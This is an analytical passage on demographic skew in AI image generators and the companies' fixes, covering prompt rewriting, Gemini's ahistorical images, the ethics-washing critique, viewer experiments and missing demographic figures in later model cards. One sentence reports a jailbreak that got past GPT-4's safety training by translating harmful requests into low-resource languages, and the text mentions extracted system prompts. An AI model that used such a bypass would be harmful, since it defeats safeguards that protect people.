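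Chris Gilliard (2024) raised a different doubt in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, published in The Atlantic, asking whether there is a right way to generate fake pictures of Nazis. A generated white soldier would match the demographics of the German army, but the picture would still show someone who never existed.

### Pictures of people return

Pichai had hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. In April Google set up a central Trust and Safety team and promised to invest more in testing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google consolidates teams with aim to create AI products faster*. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reports that the company announced on 28 August that pictures of people would return over the coming days for paying users writing in English. Google's release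 notes do not list them for individual subscribers until 9 October, or for business customers until 21 October. Free users began to get them in early 2025, about a year after the pause, according to Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

Gemini now used a new model, Imagen 3, to generate images. In *New in Gemini*, Google said it had made technical improvements, improved its evaluation sets and had people try to provoke failures. Gemini would not draw photorealistic identifiable people or minors. Google did not say how it now decided which prompts should produce a range of people, or how often the old errors still occurred. OpenAI later published results of a test for ahistorical images in its own generator, and the US government addressed the issue in federal policy in 2025.

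Friedrich and colleagues included Imagen 3 in their benchmark but do not say whether they accessed it through Gemini. The model rarely added demographic groups that did not belong. When prompts left gender and race open, it often showed a narrow range of people, the fault Google's tuning was meant to prevent.

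## 2022 to 2024: the argument that mitigation protects reputation

OpenAI published examples of DALL·E 2's demographic skew in April 2022 and took more than three months to introduce a system-level fix. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within days of a public outcry. Some critics conclude from episodes like these that companies correct skew mainly to protect their reputation and sales, and leave the underlying problem in place. Offert and Phan set out this reputational reading in the October 2022 preprint of *A Sign That Spells*, and added Gemini as an example in a longer version published in 2024. Both versions describe quick technical fixes meant to "mitigate personal discomfort, or more importantly, potential commercial loss".

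### Offert and Phan's argument

Offert and Phan write as scholars of culture and don't number their claims, but their case runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI began rewriting prompts in July 2022, as it turned DALL·E 2 into a commercial product.
2. The rewriting changed what users had typed and left the model as it was.
3. The model draws so many white people because they dominate Western visual culture. It has copied that culture accurately, so the result is not a statistical error.
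4. OpenAI calls the result "bias", which lets it avoid naming whiteness as the problem.
5. A measure that adds variety without naming whiteness removes the embarrassing pictures but does not challenge the history and institutions behind them.
6. The measure therefore mainly serves the company, which can carry on with business as usual.

The fifth claim is only implicit in their text, but the conclusion needs it.

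They use "whiteness" as the scholar Aileen Moreton-Robinson defines it, to mean the standard against which people measure differences, so the term covers more than a count of white faces. Users don't have to type "a white firefighter" to get one, because the model treats white as the default and every other group as a variation that needs a label.

Offert and Phan take the link between avoiding the word "racism" and carrying on as before from Sara Ahmed's *On Being Included* (2012), a book about diversity work in universities. Ahmed argues that institutions often prefer to talk about diversity because talk of racism makes people uncomfortable, and that a public commitment can take the place of the change it promises. Offert and Phan say that people tend to express this discomfort by falling silent or changing the subject, and they see OpenAI's preference for the word "bias" as an example.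 They also compare prompt rewriting to what Ahmed describes as liberal multiculturalism's management of difference, in which an organisation welcomes variety in a form that doesn't disturb how it operates. If a user asks for a firefighter and the system adds "Black woman" to the prompt, the user gets a usable picture and OpenAI avoids a complaint, without anyone having to ask why the model would otherwise have drawn a white man.

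Offert and Phan accept that the pictures visibly improved after July 2022. They even see an unintended benefit in the hidden words, which revealed that "person" had meant "white person" all along. A test showing that the rewriting worked would therefore not refute their argument.

Some steps in this argument are weaker than others. OpenAI left the model unchanged in July, but it had already reweighted DALL·E 2's training data. The reweighting only corrected a distortion caused by OpenAI's own filters, so it does little to rebut the charge that the company left the skew in the original data untouched.

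The claim that the model copies visual culture accurately is harder to defend. Seshadri and colleagues support it with their finding that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of gender skew disappears when one compares prompts with similar captions. But Roos and colleagues found that a model's output can be more skewed than its training data when guidance is high. Offert and Phan themselves cite Sara Hooker, who argues that a model's design, as well as its data, contributes to harm. If she is right, the preprint's "devastating accuracy" can't be the whole explanation.

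OpenAI did name whiteness in its system card for DALL·E 3, which reported that the people in early users' pictures were mainly white, young and female. Reporting the share of white faces is different from explaining why white is the default, as Offert and Phan could reply, but a technical document that lists a model's faults may not be the place to look for that explanation.

### Why they also reject the demand for more diverse data

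Many people who dislike prompt rewriting want the company to build a better dataset instead. Offert and Phan reject this too, for three reasons.

One practical problem is that collections such as LAION's are so large that researchers can search them only with software, and the main search tool for LAION runs on CLIP. An auditor looking for racist or pornographic images therefore relies on one of the models that needs auditing. This problem has become less severe since Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in one LAION collection, although they also had to use automatic classifiers.

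Another reason is that problems can arise in the model as well as in the dataset. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers (512 in CLIP) that places it near pictures with a similar meaning. Offert and Phan call this semantic compression. They think a concept such as race is absorbed into these numbers and reappears looking neutral and without a history, so they want critics to study the numerical space itself.

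The third reason is political. A critic who lists the groups missing from a dataset seems to accept that a large enough collection could stand for the whole world. Companies encourage this idea. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, announced Stable Diffusion as a file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". On this view, critics who point out gaps help the company finish its product. Offert and Phan call this complicity and include scholars like themselves in it, since people without access to the models or the means to train their own have few other options.

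In *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies of Generative Text-to-Image AI* (2025), the art historian Philipsen finds a related assumption in OpenAI's marketing. OpenAI announced that DALL·E 3 "significantly improves upon DALL-E 2" for the same prompt and illustrated this with two pictures of a chocolate chip cookie, but did not say how the newer picture was better. Philipsen argues that such claims make sense only if there is one true picture that each version comes closer to, and that this assumption hides the social conventions by which people recognise what a picture shows. If so, a company could present more varied pictures of doctors as technical progress without saying whose idea of a doctor it had adopted.

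But OpenAI's later changes don't fit the claim that companies regard their models as complete. For DALL·E 3, the company rewrote nearly all of the training captions and loosened the filters that had removed too many pictures of women. Researchers have also begun to intervene in the numerical space that Offert and Phan want critics to examine. Sambandham and Schön, for example, found a direction in that space that corresponds to "female" and used it to change the mix of people in the output.

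That would probably not satisfy Offert and Phan, because it also adds variety without confronting whiteness. It is hard to say what would satisfy them. If leaving the skew in place reproduces whiteness and correcting it conceals whiteness, no set of pictures could count against their view. This doesn't refute their argument, since they are asking what technical fixes can achieve at all, but their article doesn't offer developers a better method.

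### Shadow prompting and ethics-washing

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist, objected to prompt rewriting on different grounds. In *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, Salvaggio (2023) coined the term for changing users' requests before they reach the image model. Tech Policy Press published the article on the day DALL·E 3 reached ChatGPT subscribers. The term alludes to shadow banning, in which a social media platform lets someone post but quietly hides the posts from everyone else.

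Shadow prompting covers more than demographics. OpenAI's system also replaced the names of public figures, and it replaced the names of some living artists with general descriptions of their style. Salvaggio accepts that some of these changes are harmless or helpful, but objects that a company makes editorial decisions for millions of people without showing them the rules. One of ChatGPT's instructions told it not to create "any imagery that would be offensive", and Salvaggio asks who would be offended by it.

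Hidden changes to prompts also make research harder. In late 2022, Salvaggio found that DALL·E 2 would draw men kissing men but refused to draw women kissing women. Salvaggio inferred that OpenAI expected the second prompt to produce pornographic pictures, because so many of the web's images of women are sexual. Outsiders can discover such differences only by comparing the results of paired prompts. If the system secretly changes one prompt in a pair, the researcher will misinterpret the comparison.

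Salvaggio also doubts that the added words achieve much. A Black woman in a lab coat replaces a white man in a lab coat, but the stereotype of what a doctor looks like and does is otherwise unchanged. OpenAI had found that adding detail could create new stereotypes. For instance, if the prompt included the word "blind", the system might put a blindfold on a person or a cane in the hand of a marathon runner.

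The charge that demographic words were added secretly fits DALL·E 2 better than DALL·E 3. In December 2023, Offert and Phan asked ChatGPT for a lawyer holding a sign with nothing on it. The interface showed that ChatGPT had sent DALL·E 3 a prompt for a "young East Asian male lawyer" with a blank white sign. The trick that had exposed the hidden words in 2022 no longer worked, but the interface made it unnecessary. The instructions that produced those words were less open. When the programmer Simon Willison wrote about them in October 2023, in *Now add a walrus*, he relied on a leaked copy.

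These critics suspect what is more generally called ethics-washing, which means making a show of ethical concern to win trust or avoid regulation while leaving the practice that caused concern largely unchanged. The show might consist of published principles, an advisory board or a visible fix. Anyone who makes the charge has to establish both the motive and the lack of real change. Offert and Phan don't use the word, but their conclusion amounts to a charge of ethics-washing.

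AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, also comes close to this argument. The title of its article *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* implies a motive, and the article classes the companies' efforts as "pseudo-solutions". But its example of those efforts is more favourable to the companies. In mid-2023, researchers found that DALL·E could not draw a dark-skinned doctor treating light-skinned children, but a few months later it could. This may have been a by-product of the switch to DALL·E 3, but it was a substantive change in what the generator could draw.

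### What release dates reveal about motive

Offert and Phan's first claim is about timing. OpenAI announced its fix on 18 July 2022 and its paid beta two days later. Here is how two imaginary developers might have behaved in OpenAI's and Google's position, one who cares only about reducing skew and one who cares only about reputation:

| System | When the measure came | Sincere developer | Purely reputational developer |
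|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 103 days after the first release, 2 days before the paid beta | Acts before the first release, or at least before the audience grows | Acts before paying customers arrive |
| DALL·E 3 | After a small alpha test, before the launch | Acts before the launch | Acts before the launch |
| Gemini | In place by the launch, and Google stopped pictures of people 21 days later | Tests prompts where variety would be wrong, then launches | Tests whatever could cause a scandal, then launches |

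The two developers do much the same things because, for both, a wide release means more people can see stereotyped pictures and complain about them.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a coincidence proves:

odds after = odds before × P(timing | reputational) ÷ P(timing | sincere)

If a developer protecting its reputation has a 90% chance of acting just before a paid launch, and a sincere one has an 80% chance, then seeing a developer act at that point is only weak evidence of its motive. For someone who thought the two motives equally likely, the odds that the developer is protecting its reputation rise from 1 to 1.125, which raises the probability from 50% to 53%.

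The 103-day wait is better evidence. OpenAI knew about the skew when it let in the first users, and a developer who cared only about skew might have held the model back. If a reputational developer is twice as likely as a sincere one to wait that long, the same calculation gives a 67% probability that OpenAI's motive was reputational. The actual ratio depends on why OpenAI waited. It may have needed the time to build and test a detector, and access was limited and non-commercial at first. OpenAI has not said when it started work on the fix.

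Google's quick retreat in 2024 was no doubt a response to bad publicity, but switching off a feature takes much less time than building a correction. The affair is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a company carefully managing its image, because a company concerned only with its reputation would have tested prompts about Nazis before launch.

No company is likely to match either extreme. OpenAI employed some people who worried about stereotypes and others who worried about sales, and the same measure could please both groups.

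### Why motive still matters

Evidence that a company mitigated bias to protect its reputation is not evidence that the mitigation fails. A picture of a female engineer has the same effect on a schoolchild whatever the company's reasons for producing it, just as a clean kitchen protects a restaurant's customers even if the owner only wants to avoid bad reviews.

A developer's motive matters for prompts that get little public attention. A developer protecting its reputation has reason to correct "a CEO" and "a firefighter", which journalists try first, but little reason to spend money on prompts that nobody writes about. Baum and Villasenor found that by spring 2024, DALL·E 3's rewriting was failing on "a successful person". The reputational reading predicts this pattern, but a sincere developer with a crude detector would produce it too.

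Offert and Phan's argument also has a version that doesn't depend on motive. They write that OpenAI's solution "operates to conceal" racial injustice, which is a claim about what the measure does. Even a well-meaning developer could produce varied pictures that make an unequal society look fair. Evidence about OpenAI's intentions or the date of the paid beta would not answer this version.

### Staged release and cheap fixes

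Developers can reply that the timing follows from the purpose of a staged release, which is to find faults while they can affect few people, so corrections should come after the first users get access and before the general public does. OpenAI followed this order again with DALL·E 3, which went through outside red teaming, evaluations and mitigations before deployment. This reply explains why a fix would come shortly before a wider release. It explains less convincingly why DALL·E 2's first users got an uncorrected model, because OpenAI had already found that fault.

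They can also say that it makes sense to start with a measure that is easy to apply and reverse. OpenAI could adjust its rules when users complained about female Super Marios, whereas a mistake in training would have taken far longer to undo.

However, a company gives up little by adding a few words to a prompt, so this is weak evidence of how much it cares about bias. It can also quickly remove the words without anyone outside the company noticing.

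### Experiments on viewers

The most important reply for viewers is that changing the images changes what they think. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, who built the GPT-4 rewriting system for Stable Diffusion XL, tested this in a survey experiment reported in their 2025 paper in Scientific Reports. They preregistered it, recording their plan before collecting the data. Racial and gender bias fell among people who saw inclusive AI-generated faces and rose among those who saw non-inclusive ones. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated made no difference.

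This is direct evidence for the defenders of mitigation, since it covers both the harm from skewed pictures and the benefit from varied ones. It also suggests that labelling AI images, which some propose as a general safeguard, would not remove the effect.

A second experiment indicates how large the harm is. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, although men of all races hold only 44.3% of such jobs in the US. The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 trials, they saw photographs of six real people (one man and one woman from each of three groups, white, Asian and Black) and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had balanced the photographs for age and attractiveness.

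Participants then looked at Stable Diffusion's managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, which is about as long as people look at an image when scrolling on a phone. A control group looked at fractals, abstract patterns with no people in them. Finally, everyone repeated the first task. The table shows how often they chose the white man:

| What participants saw | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
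|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's financial managers | 32.36% | 38.20% | +5.84 |
| Fractals | 28.42% | 27.28% | −1.14 |

The two changes differ by about 7 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13), so looking at pictures for a few minutes moved people's choices about an eighth of the way from where they started (32%) to the share in the pictures (85%). A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave a similar result.

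The interval is wide, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to nearly twice the estimate. Participants also knew they were looking at AI-generated pictures of financial managers and then answered the same question as before, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts. A shift that fades within an hour would matter less, though it might never have time to fade in people who see such pictures every day.

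The study also didn't test corrected pictures of managers. In another part of it, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with a biased program made their own estimates more biased, and working with an accurate one made them more accurate. They thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. If the same holds for images, people are poor judges of how much skewed pictures affect them.

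Some related evidence comes from words instead of images. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), participants chose character traits to describe strangers from their faces, with suggestions from a simulated AI recommender. The researchers could set the recommender to reinforce, neutralise or challenge gender stereotypes. The title indicates that people's stereotyped judgements could grow or reverse.

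These results count against the idea that mitigation is only cosmetic, because more varied images can change viewers' judgements even if the company only wanted to avoid bad press. They don't settle Offert and Phan's claim about concealment. Seeing equal numbers of male and female CEOs might make people more willing to imagine a woman in the job, but also more inclined to believe that women no longer face obstacles to getting it. An experiment could test this by showing people either skewed or balanced images, then asking how common they think discrimination is and whether they support measures against it. If people who saw balanced images thought discrimination was less common and were less supportive of measures against it, Offert and Phan would have evidence of a harm that can't be detected by counting the men and women in the images.

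### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A company's spending reveals more about its motives than its timing does. A developer protecting its reputation has no reason to keep spending once the complaints stop, while a sincere one would also pay for improvements that few outsiders would notice, such as corrections for obscure prompts or less widely spoken languages. Those languages would be a good place to look for evidence. Salvaggio cites a Brown University team that got past GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data. A language model that is so much less reliable in those languages may also be worse at detecting when a prompt leaves gender open.

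OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with a lower-scoring version of the rewriting, partly for speed, which shows that it limited the delay it would accept for more variety. Every developer has such a limit, and comparing OpenAI's with the delays it accepted for other features would show whether the limit was low.

Disclosure takes less work than engineering, so a company that withholds information needs a reason. Salvaggio acknowledges one, that people can get around a filter more easily once they know how it works. This is a fair concern about requests for fake pictures of politicians, but it hardly applies to demographic words, because a user who learns that the system adds "South Asian" to some prompts can do nothing dangerous with that knowledge. A sincere developer could therefore publish its instructions, its target distribution and its failure rates. OpenAI's "12x more likely" looks more like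 the single flattering number that a company concerned only with its reputation would prefer.

A company's choice of who can test its product is also some evidence of its aims. OpenAI brought in outside red teamers for both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, but it chose them itself. Salvaggio wants independent researchers to have access to data on how companies change and block prompts, following recommendations that Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology made about shadow banning. For studying demographic skew, the most useful access would be a switch that turns off prompt rewriting. Auditors could then measure the model and the mitigation separately. They could not do this with DALL·E 2 after July 2022, and could not do it reliably with DALL·E 3.

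Persistence may be the best test, because a company that acts only for its reputation should lose interest when the press does. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, an audit from 2025, looked at a subject that rarely makes headlines. It covered 1,200 pictures of senior US hospital staff, including chief nursing officers as well as chief executives, and human raters labelled the people:

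| Generator | Men | White |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| Midjourney | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Imagen | 50.3% | 51.5% |

The raters almost never disagreed about gender, but they disagreed about ethnicity in 14.7% of cases, so the ethnicity figures in the second column are less certain. Nearly three years after OpenAI said that it had made the people in DALL·E's images more diverse, the model still depicted hospital executives overwhelmingly as white men. The company's effort may have faded, or its correction may never have covered such prompts. A single audit cannot distinguish between these explanations; that would require running the same prompts every few months, starting before the publicity died down.

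The results for Google are harder to interpret. After February 2024, its reputation was at risk from too much variety as well as too little. A company that cared only about headlines would have corrected the excess first, because that scandal was more recent. The narrow range of people that Friedrich and colleagues got from Imagen 3 fits that prediction, but the evenly mixed images of hospital executives in the other test do not. The two tests used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model, and neither tracked one version over time.

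## 2025 to 2026: published demographic figures and later reports without them

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI released the image generator built into its GPT-4o model and published figures for the gender, race and skin tone of the people in its images. It gave the same figures for DALL·E 3, so readers could compare the two generators on the same prompts. OpenAI's reports on its 2026 image generators contain no such figures. Google published similar figures in August 2024, but its later model cards also omit them.

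### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI used underspecified prompts of two kinds. Some asked for an individual, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and others for a group, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and labelled the people automatically. These are the main results:

| Perceived attribute | Individuals, DALL·E 3 | Individuals, GPT-4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, GPT-4o |
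|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |

(The gender shares for DALL·E 3's groups add up to only 96%, although OpenAI wrote that it had scaled all the figures to 100%.)

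The racial mix changed much more than the gender balance. From DALL·E 3 to GPT-4o, the white share of individuals fell by 23 percentage points and the Black share rose by 19, while the combined share of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people fell from 7% to 4%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o was less biased on all its metrics. That is true of the summary scores it used, but the fall in the Asian share moved the results further from the world's population, the standard OpenAI had announced in 2022. Neither model drew a measurable number of people in the darkest of the four skin-tone categories.

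OpenAI no longer named the world's population as its goal. It wrote that the data did not imply a single correct balance, and that when a prompt doesn't specify people's demographics, it eventually wanted the people shown to suit the user's location. Yet one of its two main scores is entropy, which rewards equal shares, so a generator that matched local demographics would lose points almost everywhere.

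The company also planned to add more diverse examples to the last stage of the model's training. This would be a model-level mitigation, unlike the prompt rewriting it had relied on since 2022. It would measure its progress on gender by entropy and the heterogeneous-output rate, which is the share of prompts that yield more than one group.

### Why 79% men can mean that many prompts never show a woman

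A split of 79% men and 21% women has a normalised entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27. It probably calculated entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results, though it does not say so. If the pictures for most prompts are heavily skewed towards one gender, the average is low even when the combined pictures look fairly mixed.

Here is an invented set of 100 prompts, with 20 pictures each, that reproduces OpenAI's published numbers:

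| Number of prompts | Pictures per prompt | Entropy of each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 men | 0 |
| 14 | 20 women | 0 |
| 23 | 18 men, 2 women | 0.47 |
| 23 | 16 men, 4 women | 0.72 |

Women appear in 418 of the 2,000 pictures, or 21%, and the average entropy is 0.27. Both genders appear for 46 of the 100 prompts, matching the 46% heterogeneous-output rate that OpenAI reported for individuals. Other combinations would also fit, but the same gender split for every prompt would not. If every prompt gave 79% men, a set of 20 pictures would include no women less than 1% of the time, so about 99% of prompts would show both genders.

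For more than half of the prompts, a user could ask 20 times and see only one gender. Few users ask that many times, and in the invented set, someone who made four pictures from a randomly chosen prompt would see both genders about one time in five.

The heterogeneous-output rate also has a weakness, because a single exception among 20 pictures is enough for a prompt to count as heterogeneous. A generator that drew women 3% of the time for every prompt would also score 46%, and it would score 95% with 100 pictures per prompt. OpenAI acknowledged that more resampling gives better results. The measure made DALL·E 3's output look more varied than it was, since the model produced more than one skin tone for 61% of prompts even though 90% of the people it drew had light skin.

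| Measure | Individuals, DALL·E 3 | Individuals, GPT-4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

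Prompts for groups score much higher on gender than prompts for one person. This is partly because 20 pictures of three workers contain 60 people, and one woman among 59 men is enough for the prompt to count as heterogeneous. But the gender entropy of 0.95 shows that GPT-4o did mix men and women when it drew several people at once. OpenAI did not report which roles men and women had in those pictures. Wan and Chang had found that stereotypes returned when DALL·E 3 drew two people with different jobs, and these scores would not reveal the same problem in GPT-4o.

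### Why DALL·E 3 had seemed to favour women

In 2023 OpenAI found that the people in early DALL·E 3 users' pictures were mainly white, young and female. Its 2025 figures for the same model show 86% men. Outside tests also disagree with each other. *INFELM* (2025), a comparison of text-to-image models, ranked DALL·E 3 best on gender but found its skin tones heavily skewed. In the 30 professions that Hammad and Sowah tested, DALL·E 3 more often favoured women.

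Different prompts can explain some of this difference. The 2023 count partly reflected what early users asked for. OpenAI wrote the prompts for the 2025 test and published only a few examples. A list of prompts with many doctors and construction workers will produce more images of men than a list with many nurses.

Changes in how ChatGPT rewrites prompts probably matter too. *ChatGPT image bias*, a newsletter article by Popular AI (2026), reports that the ethicists Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben described instructions Leben had extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. ChatGPT was instructed to specify gender and ancestry when describing people, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". According to the article, the rule was gone a month later. This report is second-hand, but it fits the other evidence. Baum and Villasenor's tests in March and April 2024 produced 20 rewritten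 prompts for "a successful person" that mentioned neither gender nor ethnicity. And if ChatGPT had still been assigning ancestries equally in 2025, DALL·E 3 could hardly have drawn 90% white people and no measurable share of Black or Indian people.

OpenAI's API may have followed different instructions. Popular AI also describes a developer's complaint from January 2024 about a prompt in which a child named Kate makes pizza with friends, which the API had rewritten to make the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 in 2025 by having a chat model call it as a tool, so a researcher using the API in the same month could have got quite different people from the same image model.

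### Accuracy when the prompt settles who appears

OpenAI also tested for overcorrection. It used prompts where the people should not vary, such as "The founding fathers", and measured how often their attributes matched the expected ones. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. The test left out explicit requests for historically inaccurate pictures, because OpenAI wants the model to comply with those.

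GPT-4o therefore drew a wider range of people when the prompt left the choice open and made fewer mistakes when it didn't. Friedrich and colleagues had already shown in their small benchmark that developers can achieve both by having a language model check the prompt first. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-4o does anything similar. A network that handles both language and images may contain more information about the Founding Fathers than a separate image generator does.

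OpenAI considered its test "saturated", meaning too easy to show further progress. Wan and colleagues had asked DALL·E 3 for images of less famous historical groups, and it got only 64.9% of the answers about race right without any diversity instruction. The two scores measure different things, but the gap suggests that a model's accuracy on the Founding Fathers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the participants in an obscure treaty. OpenAI's test also covered only groups that OpenAI regarded as demographically uniform, which excludes prompts like "a Viking", where a small amount of variety may be accurate.

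### Google's figures for Imagen 3

Google published comparable figures seven months before OpenAI. *Imagen 3* (2024), its technical report on the model Gemini later used to resume generating images of people, describes two tests of demographic skew.

The development team ran general prompts asking for people and counted how many prompts gave a homogeneous result, meaning that every picture fell in one category:

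| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People perceived as feminine | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Prompts with only one gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Prompts with only one skin-tone band | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| Prompts with only one age band | 36.2% | 25.9% |

The share of women rose by less than five points, while the share of prompts that produced images of only one gender fell by more than two thirds. A pooled percentage would not have shown most of that improvement. Google's reason for not relying on pooled shares was that a set of prompts with equal numbers of male and female stereotypes could make a biased model look fair.

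Imagen 3's result means that 84.5% of prompts produced both genders, compared with 46% of GPT-4o's prompts for individuals. The prompts differed, and Google did not publish how many pictures it made for each one in this test, so these figures do not show that its model was nearly twice as good.

A separate Google team made 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. Of the people whose gender the classifier could determine with confidence, 36% looked feminine, up from 30% with Imagen 2. The lightest three tones on the ten-point Monk scale made up 59% of the pictures, down from 71%, and the darkest two made up 0.3%, or about 40 of the 14,000. Of the people perceived as feminine, 86% looked under 35, compared with 60% of those perceived as masculine.

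Imagen 2 generated Gemini's pictures during the February 2024 affair, and Google's own figures show that the model leaned towards light-skinned men. That makes it more likely that the Black and Asian soldiers came from instructions added around the model, as Platformer had reported, than from the model's own defaults.

### What the later reports contain

OpenAI introduced its next image model in December 2025 with a launch post, *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025). The post covers editing, speed, text rendering and the drawing of many small faces, but gives no figures on the demographics of the faces.

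OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, with a "thinking" mode that can search the web and reason before generating an image. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a test of 3,112 pictures made from prompts designed to provoke violations of company policy. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times. In the standard mode, 99.1% of the pictures were either harmless or would have been blocked. The card also covers biological risk and invisible watermarks, but not demographic representation.

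OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) is more detailed and breaks its safety results into nine categories, including hate, extremism and abuse. For each of the two new models, 0.36% of the prompts in the hate category led to a violating image that would have reached the user. The card again includes no count by gender, race or skin tone, and no test for ahistorical images.

The hate category can't replace demographic figures, because a skewed set of pictures doesn't break any rule. Tests with hostile prompts are also poorly suited to finding demographic skew, which appears when people make ordinary requests.

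Google's cards follow a similar pattern:

| Document | Date | Demographic results |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 technical report | August 2024 | Gender, skin tone, age, homogeneous prompts |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o addendum | March 2025 | Gender, race, skin tone, heterogeneous prompts, ahistorical images |
| Imagen 4 card | May 2025 | None, but mentions tests of representation |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image card | November 2025 | None |
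| GPT Image 1.5 launch post | December 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card | February 2026 | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 card | April 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image card | June 2026 | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 card | September 2026 | None |

A missing figure doesn't prove that a company stopped testing. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) states that specialised teams outside the development group evaluated the model for "representation", but it gives no results. OpenAI may likewise have kept running its 2025 tests on every later model without publishing the results.

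The format accounts for some of the difference. Google published its Imagen 3 figures in a long technical report, whereas its cards are summaries, and the Gemini image cards refer readers to the cards of the underlying language models for further safety details. Still, the cards have room for many measurements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) recommends the model for "historically accurate scenes" and lists limitations such as blurry small text, but does not describe the people the model draws by default. Its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) compares up to seven configurations and rival models on tasks such as infographics and character editing, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) compares up to ten and adds a category for social media trends. Both 2026 cards mention an automatic check on the diversity of artistic styles.

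OpenAI's omission is harder to explain by format, because it had published these measurements in the same kind of document and promised to use two of them to track its progress. Without new figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the extra training examples it planned had any effect. Concern about its reputation could explain the omission, but so could a belief that newer risks, such as convincing deepfakes and instructions for making toxins, deserve the space more.

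### The US order on "woke AI"

Between the GPT-4o addendum and the later OpenAI cards, demographic corrections became a US federal policy issue. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". One of its examples is an AI model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures.

The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on how agencies should write these principles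 into contracts and what documentation they should request from vendors. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay to have its system removed.

The order applies to government purchases, and companies can still sell other models to the public. It defines a large language model by its ability to answer in natural language, so it doesn't seem to cover stand-alone image generators. It is less clear whether it covers the image output of a chatbot that also generates pictures.

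The administration argues that people increasingly rely on AI for facts, and that a model is unreliable if it sacrifices accuracy to a demographic goal. It holds that the government should be reluctant to regulate private products but may decide what it buys. Critics see this purchasing power as a form of pressure. Senator Edward Markey urged AI companies to resist, arguing that the government was unconstitutionally trying to change their products' output. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, of the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, rejected the idea that "woke AI" exists and contrasted AI that discriminates with AI that works for everyone.

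The principles are easy to apply to "the Founding Fathers", because there is a historical fact to get right, but much harder to apply to "a doctor", because no historical record determines whether the next picture should show a woman. A developer who keeps the mix of doctors found in web images is choosing a target distribution, as is one who aims for equal shares. The exception for judgments that users can readily see may favour visible prompt rewriting over the hidden rewriting that OpenAI used in 2022.

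There is no evidence that the order is the reason the figures are missing. Google had already left them out of its Imagen 4 card two months before Trump signed the order, and none of the later cards mentions it.

### What outsiders have found in newer generators

Because the companies publish so little, independent audits are the main evidence about current products. The most direct is *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), which tested the versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available in late January 2026. It used four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". It ran each prompt 400 times on each model, producing 3,200 pictures in total.

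More than 96% of the people in both models' images looked white. The models differed sharply on gender, with Google's producing more women and OpenAI's producing more men, who also had lighter skin. A single rule such as "add more women" would therefore help only OpenAI's model.

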